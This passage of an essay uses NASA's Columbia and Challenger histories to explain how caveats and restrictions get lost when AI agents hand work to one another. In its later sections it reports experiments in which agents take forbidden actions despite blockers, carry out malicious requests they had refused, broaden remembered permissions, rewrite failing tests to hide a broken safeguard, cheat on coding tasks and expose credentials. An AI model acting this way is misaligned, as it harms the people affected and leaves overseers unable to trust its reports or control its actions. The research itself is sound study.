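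The front edge of the wing got less attention. It had panels of reinforced carbon-carbon instead of tiles, and the engineers assessed them with a similar formula, calibrated in 1984 by firing ice at the material. The formula indicated that debris would go through a panel if it hit at an angle of more than 15 degrees. The foam hit a panel in only one of the scenarios for its path, at 21 degrees. The analysts reasoned that a panel would survive even that, because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

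At 7:00 on 24 January, the engineers presented their findings to Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering support group for the flight. So many colleagues came that some stood in the hallway. The presenters stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside its tested range. They concluded that their limited analysis did not show a danger to the flight, which is weaker than showing that there was no danger. Photographs of the wing might have settled the question, but managers had turned down the engineers' requests for them.

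Edward Tufte, an expert at Yale on presenting information, later analyzed one of their slides. Its title begins "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism", which sounds like good news about the damage but refers to the choice of test models. The slide sorts 11 short sentences into six levels of importance, and the fact that the foam was 640 times larger than the test pieces appears at the very bottom. Tufte suggested using the phrase "Irrelevance of Two Models" in the title instead. He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", ranging in meaning from a detectable effect in a calibration test to enough damage to kill everyone.

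Tufte's criticisms are fair, but the slide may not have made much difference that morning. The engineers explained the problem of size aloud, and McCormack didn't bring their slides to the next meeting, although copies circulated by email.

At that meeting, which began at 8:00, McCormack gave an oral summary to the Mission Management Team, the senior group in charge of the flight, chaired by Linda Ham. The discussion took about three minutes, compared with 40 for the engineers' briefing. McCormack described Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool" and didn't mention that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in its tests. He did say that one case was unfinished and that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle. He added that nobody saw a safety issue "yet". Ham restated this as no issue for the mission, though some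 tiles might need replacing afterwards, and McCormack agreed. The official minutes omitted the foam strike.

| Qualification | Engineers' analysis | 7:00 briefing | 8:00 meeting | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict on the carbon panels was an extrapolation from tests with ice | Present | Not fully explained | Absent | Absent |
| The foam was far larger than Crater's test pieces | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |
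| Nobody knew exactly where the foam had hit | Present | Present | In McCormack's summary but not in Ham's restatement | Absent |
| One case was unfinished | Present | Present | In McCormack's summary but not in Ham's restatement | Absent |

The reservation about the panels was the first to be dropped and the most important. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that the foam struck the front edge of the wing near panel 8.

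The managers did recover one of the four. Two days after the meeting, Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the assessment, emailed McCormack that Ham had probably come away thinking the analysis was complete. McCormack corrected this at the next meeting. By then the engineers had finished the last case and judged it safe too. Rocha could spot the misunderstanding because he knew both what the engineers had found and what Ham had heard, but nobody made a similar correction about the panels.

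Compression explains only part of what went wrong. McCormack said plainly in his three minutes that the analysis was uncertain, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that nobody asked a technical question or requested a written analysis. It also found that Ham hurried the discussion towards a conclusion she had already reached, which years of foam strikes without serious harm had made easy to accept. Fuller summaries help a listener who would otherwise never hear a reservation, but not one who hears it and disregards it.

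### Inferences in place of evidence

In *Organizations* (1958), the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon had already named much of this "uncertainty absorption", which occurs when someone draws inferences from evidence and then communicates only the inferences. The recipient can check whether the message is consistent with itself and with other messages, but must otherwise trust the source. This gives considerable influence to whoever draws the inferences.

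The process March and Simon described is ordinary in organizations, because senior managers who examined all the evidence themselves would have time for little else. But when people pass on an inference without the evidence, the next person may not know the question was ever open. The engineers began with a model that predicted a hole right through the tile, then used their own judgement of the model to conclude that there would be "no burn-through". Ham received that conclusion without the prediction or the reasons for setting it aside.

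Information theory has a formal counterpart, the data-processing inequality. Let X be the state of the world, such as whether a panel has a hole in it. Let Y be the full record of an investigation and Z a summary whose author sees only Y. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) is the amount by which reading Y reduces uncertainty about X. In plain words, rewriting a report cannot add information about the world that the report didn't contain. The loss that Chu and Shen measured in agents' probability reports is the difference between the two sides. If a second summary draws only on the first, a third only on the second, and so on, the information can stay the same or shrink at each step but can never grow:

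I(X; Z₅) ≤ I(X; Z₄) ≤ … ≤ I(X; Z₁) ≤ I(X; Y).

Summaries can still be useful despite the inequality. A summary that keeps everything relevant to X loses no information about X, and a manager with three minutes will learn more from half a page than from 300 pages. The inequality means only that later writers, however skilled, can't recover information about X that a summary left out if they work from that summary alone.

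Suppose an agent's record contains a caveat, and each of five successive writers keeps it with probability 0.9 if it is still there. The chance that it survives all five summaries is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the last reader misses the caveat about four times in ten. For it to survive 90% of the time, each writer would have to keep it about 98% of the time.

The calculation assumes that all caveats are equally likely to be kept. In practice, some are easier to keep because every writer can see that they matter. If the average chance of keeping a caveat is still 0.9, somewhat more than 59% will survive, but the losses will fall mostly on caveats that look unimportant. Those can include important facts, such as the pumps' software version in the hospital example.

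If the fifth writer can read the original record as well as the fourth summary, they can restore a caveat that the fourth writer dropped. They still have a 0.9 chance of keeping a caveat they see, regardless of how many summaries came before. Z₅ now depends on Y directly, so the information it can carry about X is limited by I(X; Y) instead of I(X; Z₄). This assumes that the writer reads the record and doesn't miss the caveat among 300 pages.

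### Eight lives and a 300-character note

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this on AI agents in 56 small worlds, each a text program with hidden rules. In each life, an agent reads a screen, types some actions and reads the result, until it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or sets off something that ends the life. Nobody tells it what the goal is. Five marks on the screen show its progress, so a life scores from 0 to 5.

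In one of the worlds, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one other move first. If the agent takes too long, the life ends. The agent has to complete the operation four times to win.

The layout and starting values change with every life, so a list of winning moves is useless to the next player and only the rules are worth passing on. When an agent's own 300-character note fails to convey the rules, lack of space isn't the reason, because the rules of every world fit into that length. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest model in the experiment, reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with a 300-character note from the designer, compared with 0.6% without one.

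Liu compared four ways of playing eight lives:

- **Memory:** one agent plays all eight lives and keeps everything it has seen.
- **Relay:** eight agents play one life each. Each agent gets only a 300-character note from the agent before it, and writes the next note from that note and its own life.
- **Compaction relay:** this works like the relay, except that an agent can read the record of all earlier lives when it writes its note. It can't see that record while it plays.
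- **Record relay:** eight agents play one life each, and each gets the complete record of the earlier lives instead of a note.

All six models did worse in the relay than with memory. Over lives five to eight, GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.12 marks in the relay and 4.57 with memory, while GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 1.94 and 2.52. Liu also expressed the loss as a share of what an agent with memory gains over one that knows nothing. On this measure, 19% of the learning was lost in GPT-6 Astra's notes and 48% in GPT-5.6 Luna's, with GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra in between. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the relay did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life, and for the other two it did worse.

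The two remaining conditions show where the loss comes from. If M, F, C and R are the average scores for memory, record relay, compaction relay and relay, then

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

The first bracket is the loss from changing the agent, since both sides have the complete history. The second is the loss from compressing that history into 300 characters once. The third is the additional loss from writing each note from the previous note. Liu measured all three for three models, testing each model on the ten worlds where it lost the most.

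| Model | Total loss in marks | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Liu detected no loss in performance from changing the agent. GPT-6 Astra's fresh agents did slightly better than the agent that had worked from the start. GPT-5.6 Terra's did slightly worse, but the difference was within the range of chance. The record included screens and actions but not the earlier agents' reasoning, which the fresh agents evidently didn't need.

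Repeated compression did the most damage to the two stronger models. When each writer could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 40%, apparently because it was worse at summarizing a long record. These percentages may be slightly too high, because Liu picked the worlds for their large losses, and some of them probably had unlucky relay runs that any second attempt would have improved on. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost, or about 61%. GPT-6 Astra recovered 0.45 of 0.54 marks on the 29 worlds where Liu tried it.

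A separate model graded the notes fact by fact, and its results help explain the pattern. In GPT-6.1 Sol's relay notes, a fact that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time, close to the 0.9 in the illustration above. But a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. A chain with those two rates would level off with about 56% of the facts in its notes, and the actual notes levelled off at about 50%. They stopped improving when each new life added about as many facts as each rewriting lost.

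Some rules take several lives to work out. In any one life, the agent sees a lamp blink or an operation fail and can't tell why, so it has no reason to include the observation in the 300 characters it can pass on. The next agent might have compared the observation with a similar event, but it never learns of it. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in worlds it could solve within two lives and about one mark in those that took it more than four. Weaker models also lost little in worlds they couldn't learn even with memory, because they had nothing to hand over. With better models, the problem may therefore shift to harder tasks rather than disappear.

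Columbia's engineers, by contrast, understood that Crater was outside its range and said so. Telling McCormack to repeat every reservation might have helped, but instructions did little for Liu's agents. On its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 in the ordinary relay, 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when the note had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Access to the record raised the score to 3.47. Longer notes also helped, with a score of 3.83 at 1,500 characters, probably because they had room for observations that nobody could yet explain. Extending the notes to 3,000 characters brought no further gain.

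People may be better at this than models. Liu adapted the design from a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of people passed messages about unfamiliar video games and learned about as fast as individuals who kept playing. But the people played two lives each, and later players in a chain could reuse a route that had worked. Nobody has tested people in Liu's worlds.

The worlds are small, and Liu doesn't claim that the losses would be as large in real work. The practical advice is still easy to follow. Many systems keep a running summary and add new events to it, so each version builds on the one before. Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the agents' context windows and giving it to whichever component writes the next summary. In the hospital pipeline, the summarizer would read the records of agents A and B as well as their half-pages.

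### Doubt that a handoff leaves out

The losses so far have mostly been of content, but a handoff can also convey a finding accurately without showing how uncertain it was. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, call the result confidence laundering. A component makes a doubtful choice and passes it on in a tidy form, such as a search query, a filled-in field or a fluent answer, and the next component treats it as more certain than it is.

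Their argument starts from the fact that a component usually has to settle on one output. Suppose an agent gives three search queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case, and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. If it sends the most probable query, the search tool receives the same text both times. Any score that a later component computes from that text alone will also be the same in both cases. This is the data-processing inequality again, with the agent's doubt in the place of X. The later component may still detect that the search results look poor, but it can't detect that the agent nearly searched for something else.

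Shi and colleagues measured how much doubt different handoffs preserve. They chose Qwen-1.5B, a small model, because it is often unsure, and had it use web search to answer questions from HotpotQA, most of which require combining facts from several sources. They ran each question 20 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and counted the model as uncertain when its answers scattered across groups. Then they tested how well a predictor could identify the uncertain cases from what the model handed over. They scored the predictor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random uncertain case above a random confident one. Guessing scores 0.5.

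| What the handoff contains | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.618 |
| The answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 |
| The answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 |
| The answer and the model's hidden state | 0.874 |

The hidden state is the set of numbers inside the model as it produces the answer. Shi and colleagues propose that components should pass some of this, which they call "latent uncertainty", along with their outputs. The measurements support the idea that a bare answer leaves out most of the doubt behind it, at least for one small model and one kind of question. They show that a predictor can recognize uncertain cases, but not that a pipeline makes better decisions as a result. The claim that doubts lost at one handoff grow into errors across a whole system is supported mostly by argument, not measurements.

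Passing hidden states would also be awkward in practice because many developers use commercial models whose internals they can't see, different models use different internal formats, and a hospital manager couldn't read the numbers. For most pipelines, the more useful comparison is between the second and third rows of the table, where a written description did considerably better than a score. A description can include the reason for a doubt, and the reason often determines what to do about it. For example, an agent should ask if it is unsure which pump the hospital means, but search again if it found only half of the safety notices.

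NASA also had something like a hidden state. The crowd outside the 7:00 briefing was a sign of how worried the engineers were, but no summary of the analysis would have included the crowd.

An expression of doubt can also survive a handoff but change its meaning. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how signals of uncertainty move between components and from there to people and institutions. It reports no new experiments, but it catalogues ways this process fails. In what it calls object drift, a statement about the reliability of one thing turns into a statement about another, as when a component treats a score for a retrieved passage as a score for the final answer. In a role mismatch, a signal meant for one purpose is used for a more demanding one. For instance, a rough score for ranking drafts might later be used to decide whether a draft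 goes out without human review.

Object drift occurred when Columbia's engineers applied the word "conservative" to Crater's prediction for a block of foam. The word was true of Crater's predictions for small debris, but the block was hundreds of times larger. A numerical confidence score wouldn't have helped, because the error was in what the word referred to.

Xia and colleagues therefore propose that a signal of uncertainty should come with a statement of what it is about, how it was produced and what decisions it can support. They acknowledge that simple scores pass easily between components but convey little, while richer statements are harder for the next component to use. They also find much less research on what people and institutions do with such statements than on how models produce them. So there is little evidence about whether the manager who reads the hospital pipeline's final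 page would act differently if that page explained the uncertainty well.

The full record doesn't contain doubts that nobody wrote down. A pipeline's designers can recover some of that doubt by asking the same model the same question 20 times, as Shi and colleagues did, and seeing how much the answers differ. NASA's managers had no such option. The method costs 20 times as much, and agreement shows only that the model is consistent, just as Crater would have given the same depth all 20 times for the same block of foam.

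## Warnings that are reclassified as acceptable

News of the foam strike did not alarm Columbia's managers, because foam had been falling off the fuel tank since the first shuttle flight and NASA had classified the problem as an acceptable risk. It had done the same with O-ring damage before Challenger. In both cases people knew about the problem for years, and flying with it gradually became normal.

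### The O-rings from 1977 to 1985

The O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The joints had a record of trouble going back to 1977, four years before the first flight. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), early tests implied that the design had a serious flaw, but Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not accept this.

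Once the shuttle was flying, some boosters came back with damaged O-rings. Vaughan found that the work group responsible for the boosters handled each incident in much the same way:

1. Inspectors find an anomaly, meaning damage that the engineers had not predicted.
2. The work group treats it as an escalated risk.
3. Engineers look for the cause, fix it, and use tests and calculations to work out how much damage the joint can tolerate.
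4. If the damage is within that limit, the group declares the joint an "Acceptable Risk", the official status that every component needs before a launch.
5. The shuttle flies again, usually without O-ring damage. When damage does reappear, the group judges it against the analysis it already has.

The standard shifts at the last step. The engineers originally predicted no damage, but after the first incident their analysis allowed for some, and they could extend it after later incidents. Suppose a group accepts damage up to 20% worse than the worst it has already explained. After ten such decisions, its limit is about six times the original (1.2¹⁰). The group would probably refuse a sixfold increase if someone proposed it all at once.

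NASA raised its official level of concern. In December 1982 it classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", its term for a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. In July 1985, after damage to a secondary O-ring showed that the primary one had failed, the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint on later flights. But he regularly waived it, and the flights continued.

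Vaughan argues that the engineers received these warnings, which look clear in hindsight, as weak, mixed or routine signals. A weak signal, such as damage that seems to come from a peculiarity of one joint, is hard to interpret when it arrives. A mixed signal combines bad news with good. Most launches caused no O-ring damage, so a bad flight was usually followed by good ones, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. A routine signal comes so often that people stop treating it as news. The shuttle was a new, reusable kind of vehicle, so its engineers expected to find something to repair after every flight.

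Each decision was also based on real engineering. The group had measurements and a plausible local cause, and it had followed every procedure, which reassured its members that they were right. They knew that the joints were holding but didn't know why. Finding out would have required a long halt for tests, which concern about cost and schedule discouraged. Because the group treated each incident separately, it also missed what the incidents had in common. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers plotted the damage against temperature for all the launches and found that damage correlated with cold weather.

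Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, objected that nobody had designed the O-rings to erode, so erosion was "not something from which safety can be inferred". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later reprinted the passage. Feynman put the chance of failure at around 1% per flight. At that rate, the 24 flights before Challenger's last one would all have succeeded about 79% of the time (0.99²⁴), so their success was weak evidence that the risk was any lower.

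Accounts still differ on what the managers believed. The Commission wrote that NASA minimized the joint problems in briefings. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the Commission also concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan thinks the managers trusted their own analysis. Mulloy's waivers fit either account, since a manager would have signed them whether he wanted to keep flying despite a known danger or considered the danger under control.

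### How foam became a maintenance problem

NASA's original requirements allowed no debris from the critical part of the fuel tank, apart from normal wear of the insulation during ascent. The shuttle's tiles and wing panels had to withstand only tiny impacts, of less than 0.006 foot-pounds. On the first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had trouble clearing Columbia to fly if they had known this would happen. But Columbia landed safely, and shuttles kept doing so, with an average of 143 dents in their tiles per flight.

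Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam near where the shuttle attached to the tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified seven cases of foam breaking off this ramp.

| Launch | Foam lost from the ramp | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | In-Flight Anomaly, closed after tile repairs |
| January 1990 | Part of a patch 28 inches across | In-Flight Anomaly, closed with trapped gas as the suspected cause |
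| June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Two In-Flight Anomalies, closed under different labels |
| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | None, because nobody noticed until 2003 |
| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | None, because nobody noticed until 2003 |
| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | An "action", due after the next launch |
| January 2003 | About 1,200 cubic inches | The foam that hit Columbia's wing |

When NASA classified a problem as an In-Flight Anomaly, a named part of the agency was formally required to resolve it or show that it didn't threaten the shuttle or crew before the next launch. In 1983 the managers of the shuttle itself met this requirement by repairing the tiles, and their paperwork didn't mention correcting the loss of foam.

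NASA gradually came to describe foam loss with milder labels. "In family" meant that NASA had seen a problem before and had analyzed and understood it. An "accepted risk" was a known threat that NASA could not eliminate but considered unlikely to recur. Foam loss didn't fit either label well, because it kept happening and NASA didn't understand why. From 1990, foam was also a "turnaround issue", meaning a repair job between flights. After the June 1992 loss, one office closed its anomaly as an accepted risk, while another closed its own by saying that foam loss was not a safety issue. Over time, people used these two descriptions almost interchangeably, even though calling something an accepted risk means acknowledging that it is dangerous.

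The labels also contributed to structural secrecy, because a manager in another office could see that foam was an accepted risk without seeing how weak the case for accepting it was. NASA had no process for updating a hazard analysis when new anomalies occurred, so the label could remain after the reasons for it no longer held.

NASA's response to foam shedding on a November 1997 flight shows how far its standard had moved. Columbia came back with 308 debris marks, an unusual number, so engineers spent nine flights testing ways to reduce the shedding. NASA closed the anomaly once the shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which was roughly the level of earlier flights and still far more than the design requirements allowed.

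The decision that mattered most for Columbia came after a piece of ramp foam broke off in October 2002 and gouged the insulation on one of the boosters. On 31 October, managers reviewed the case for flying again. The presentation noted that foam had never endangered a shuttle in 112 flights. By the formula above, a 1% risk of disaster per flight would still produce a record that good about a third of the time. The presentation also claimed, wrongly, that the ramp's design had not changed, and it described the chance of losing foam as no higher or lower than on previous flights. The Board noted that this could equally have meant the chance was just as high as before.

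NASA's headquarters safety office told the same meeting that foam had a 99% probability of staying on that area. The office had used only the last 61 flights, which left out three earlier losses that NASA knew about. It also assumed that the left and right ramps were equally likely to lose foam, although nobody had ever seen the right one lose any. With two ramps on each of 61 flights, one loss among 122 ramps is 0.8%, which would account for the figure. Dividing the four losses NASA knew about by the roughly 70 flights with usable pictures would have given a loss rate of nearly 6%, and the Board's figure was about 10%.

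NASA's photo analysts had recommended treating the October loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, like every earlier ramp loss that NASA had noticed. Instead, a group that included Linda Ham met and assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix. The deadline fell after the next launch and was later postponed until after Columbia's planned return. Delaying the next flight would have threatened the space station's construction schedule, which NASA's leaders were watching closely. The rules did not require anyone to discuss an action before a launch, and the documents for Columbia's Flight Readiness Review, the formal review before each flight, contain no discussion of the October strike.

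### When a requirement becomes a caveat

NASA could classify the same missing foam as an "action" or an In-Flight Anomaly, but only an anomaly had to be dealt with before the next launch. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for AI pipelines. A finding is semantically available if it still appears in the handoff to the next component, and operationally preserved if it still restricts what that component may do.

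In one example, a pipeline has to send a document outside the company before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. A reviewer agent correctly reports this as a blocker, a condition that rules out an action until somebody resolves it. The handoff then describes the approval as a formality that can wait. The agent that receives the handoff, called the executor, acknowledges that the approval is missing and tries to send the document anyway.

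Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 episodes of this kind with GPT-5.4-mini, MiniMax-M2.7, two versions of Qwen3.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without extended reasoning. The reviewer found the blocker in every episode, so any failure came after the review. The executor saw the handoff but not the full policy behind it. The researchers then compared ways of writing the handoff.

| Type of handoff | What it does | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action |
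|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Passes on the blocker as it stands | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral | Leaves the approval for a later component to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Multihop compression | Summarizes the case through several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated low-risk framing | Keeps describing the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation | Treats the blocker as an adjustment to an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
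| Precedent substitution | Cites a similar past case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |

A blocker is deactivated when it no longer works as a condition on the action, because the handoff either softened it or left out something essential. Much of the damage from multihop compression came from such omissions, similar to the caveats that disappeared on the way to Columbia's managers. Ownership deferral deactivated fewer blockers but led to forbidden actions almost twice as often. Precedent substitution probably most resembles what happened at NASA, where past flights took the place of an analysis of the next one.

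Sun and colleagues gave each of 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, to two executors, which took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The researchers then restored four things to the handoffs: an explicit instruction to stop, the unmet condition, the person or office that could resolve it, and a safe alternative. Forbidden actions fell to 0%, and the share of runs in which the executor recognized the blocker rose from 6.2% to 99.2%.

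The instruction to stop had the most effect. In a separate test with newly written handoffs, adding only that instruction cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while adding only the unmet condition cut it to 73.4%. An executor that reads "approval is missing" still has to decide whether that matters, much as NASA's managers had to decide whether foam mattered.

Another fix was to leave the damaged handoff unchanged and tell the executor to check for authorization. This reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. But 95.3% of the handoffs still contained a deactivated blocker, so the next component to read such a handoff would need the same instruction. A pipeline may therefore behave safely in a test only because one component checks for authorization.

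These rates don't show how often real pipelines turn requirements into caveats. The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions, and the researchers deliberately induced most of the changes. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let caveats stop it, so some forbidden actions followed directly from its instructions. Results also varied widely between models. Across all conditions, DeepSeek V4 Pro with extended reasoning took the forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes, while GPT-5.4-mini never did.

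A judgement can stop guiding action even without a handoff. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that identified a malicious request as dangerous and explicitly refused it, then began carrying it out a few steps later. Nothing in the software made the refusal final.

### Facts that survive without their restrictions

Sun and colleagues studied conditions on what an agent may do. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *Facts Without Rules* that conditions on what an agent may disclose are also fragile. Their 36 scenarios mix facts that the next agent needs with private details and restrictions such as "for the scheduler only". For instance, a coordinator may need to know that someone is busy at three o'clock, but not that they are seeing an immigration lawyer.

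Wang and colleagues scored how well facts and restrictions survived the handoff, from 0 if all were missing to 1 if all were intact.

| Model | Restrictions, ordinary handoffs | Restrictions, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

With the 25-word limit, between a quarter and two-fifths of the restrictions disappeared completely, while none of the needed facts did. A larger model showed the same pattern. The researchers suspected that models were treating restrictions as background, but labelling them as instructions instead of context made no consistent difference, so the cause is still unclear.

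How often the next agent disclosed a private detail depended heavily on the wording of the restriction in the handoff. GPT-5-mini disclosed the detail in 44 of 48 cases when there was no restriction, 35 when it was advised to "use discretion", 6 when it was asked to consider not disclosing the detail, and 2 when it was told not to. Like "use discretion", the label "accepted risk" suggests caution without telling anyone what to do.

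The most reliable fix was a separate field that listed who was allowed to see each fact. With it, neither GPT-5-mini nor DeepSeek-R1-32B leaked anything in 48 cases. But the researchers had filled in the field correctly themselves. When they reversed its contents, the models leaked about as often as they did with no restriction, so the fix depends on the person or system that fills in the field getting it right.

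GPT-5-mini leaked in 20 of 48 cases even when it worked alone with the complete restrictions, so handoffs were not the only source of leaks. The scenarios also concern privacy, so they are only indirect evidence about safety warnings. In both these scenarios and NASA's foam decisions, a judgement came with conditions, and the conditions were easier to lose than the judgement itself.

### Agents that remember

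NASA's reclassification took years and depended on a record of successful flights. In both experiments, the reclassification happened within a single task, and the agent that acted had no record of past success to make it complacent. The outcome resembles normalization of deviance, but the process is more like summarizing information badly.

Agents with persistent memory, which keep notes or records between sessions, are a better test. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that maintaining this memory can change what a record may be used for as well as its content. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated rewriting could turn a mild preference into a strong one, but as an illustration rather than a measured result.

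Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, measured what happens when an agent remembers a harmless permission. Users asked agents to do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old file, and told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents wrote notes about these instructions, and the researchers loaded the notes into new sessions with far more serious tasks. Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary checks less than 1% of the time. With them, Sonnet 4.6 did so 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 35% to 58% of the time, depending on the type of task.

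The researchers explain this in terms of scope. Suppose the hospital manager tells an agent not to report overdue maintenance on pumps in storage. An accurate note would be

m₁ = (don't report, pumps in storage),

but the agent might write

m₂ = (don't report, any pump).

An agent that follows m₁ exactly does no harm, but one that follows m₂ also ignores overdue maintenance on pumps attached to patients. The researchers rated 599 notes and found that 93% were broader than the user's instruction. Accurate notes would not solve the whole problem, because complete transcripts of the earlier sessions also raised the rate of unsafe actions, to between 10% and 60% for the same two models. The agents given transcripts broadened the permission themselves when they read it.

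Another of their experiments is closer to the O-ring history. Agents repeatedly encountered a software test that failed because it was out of date, and correctly updated it. Then they encountered a test that failed because a safeguard really was broken. After ten legitimate repairs, Claude Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82% of episodes when it had its notes and 3% when it did not, usually by rewriting the test to expect the faulty result. In one case, agents changed a test to require the software to let unknown users delete data. NASA's engineers also began with sound explanations for particular anomalies and ended with a standard that the fault could pass.

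After just one legitimate repair, Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 54% of episodes. The effect depends on the model. On a separate benchmark that measures cheating on impossible coding tasks, notes from earlier repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents exposed credentials more often as they accumulated memories of routine work. They filled agents' memories with up to 20,000 tokens of this work, then gave them tasks that could expose passwords or other credentials. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.4, on two agent platforms. The rate of exposure rose with the amount of memory in all seven combinations they tried, and no agent ever flagged the problem. They suggest that routine work with configuration files may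 make handling credentials seem normal, or that a longer memory may distract the agent from its safety instructions. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and only the first resembles normalization.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested whether the order of events mattered, using AI office assistants whose failures were mostly disclosing or misusing information from earlier tasks. When they shuffled the assistants' past interactions, risk still rose as memory grew, though the size of the increase changed for some memory designs. At NASA the order was essential, because each accepted incident became part of the standard for judging the next. Vaughan thinks the same damage would have been a clear warning if it had arrived all at once.

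The existing experiments show that agents can extend an old permission beyond its original scope and that risk can grow as agents accumulate memory, but they don't show that agents loosen a standard one step at a time. To test this, researchers could give one agent a series of pump faults, each slightly worse than the last and each followed by a week without harm to a patient. A second agent would see the same faults in a single batch. If agents normalize deviance as NASA did, the first agent should accept a fault that the second reports.

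## Who can raise an alarm, and what it takes to be heard

NASA's engineers sometimes objected to problems that the agency had classified as acceptable. Some of them warned their superiors of danger on the night before Challenger's launch, and again during Columbia's last flight, but the warnings changed nothing.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. A later forecast put it at about 26°F at the next morning's planned launch time, far colder than the conditions they had qualified the boosters for. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative there, asked them to prepare charts and recommend a minimum launch temperature. He wanted engineers rather than managers to make the decision.

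A first call began at 5:45 that evening, and two NASA managers understood it differently. Judson Lovingood told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol had seemed to want a delay. He had suggested informing Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle at the next level up. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to tell Aldrich. That afternoon, the team in charge of the launch had asked its members to call if any problems arose.

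The main call started at about 8:45, with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida who could hear but not see one another. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold makes an O-ring harder, so it takes longer to seal the joint after ignition. He compared it to trying to plug a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. His main evidence was a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F, the coldest so far. Hot gas had got past the first seal and turned the grease behind it jet black. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had far more soot, but he couldn't quantify his concern when the others asked him to.

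Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the recommendation, which was not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

The charts behind the engineers' argument against launching were weak. Vaughan explains that the engineers had hurried to get a decision before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. They divided up the charts and faxed them without reviewing them together, and NASA managers found errors that contradicted the argument. Boisjoly had also reused a chart unchanged from an earlier presentation, and it included the reasons for continuing to fly.

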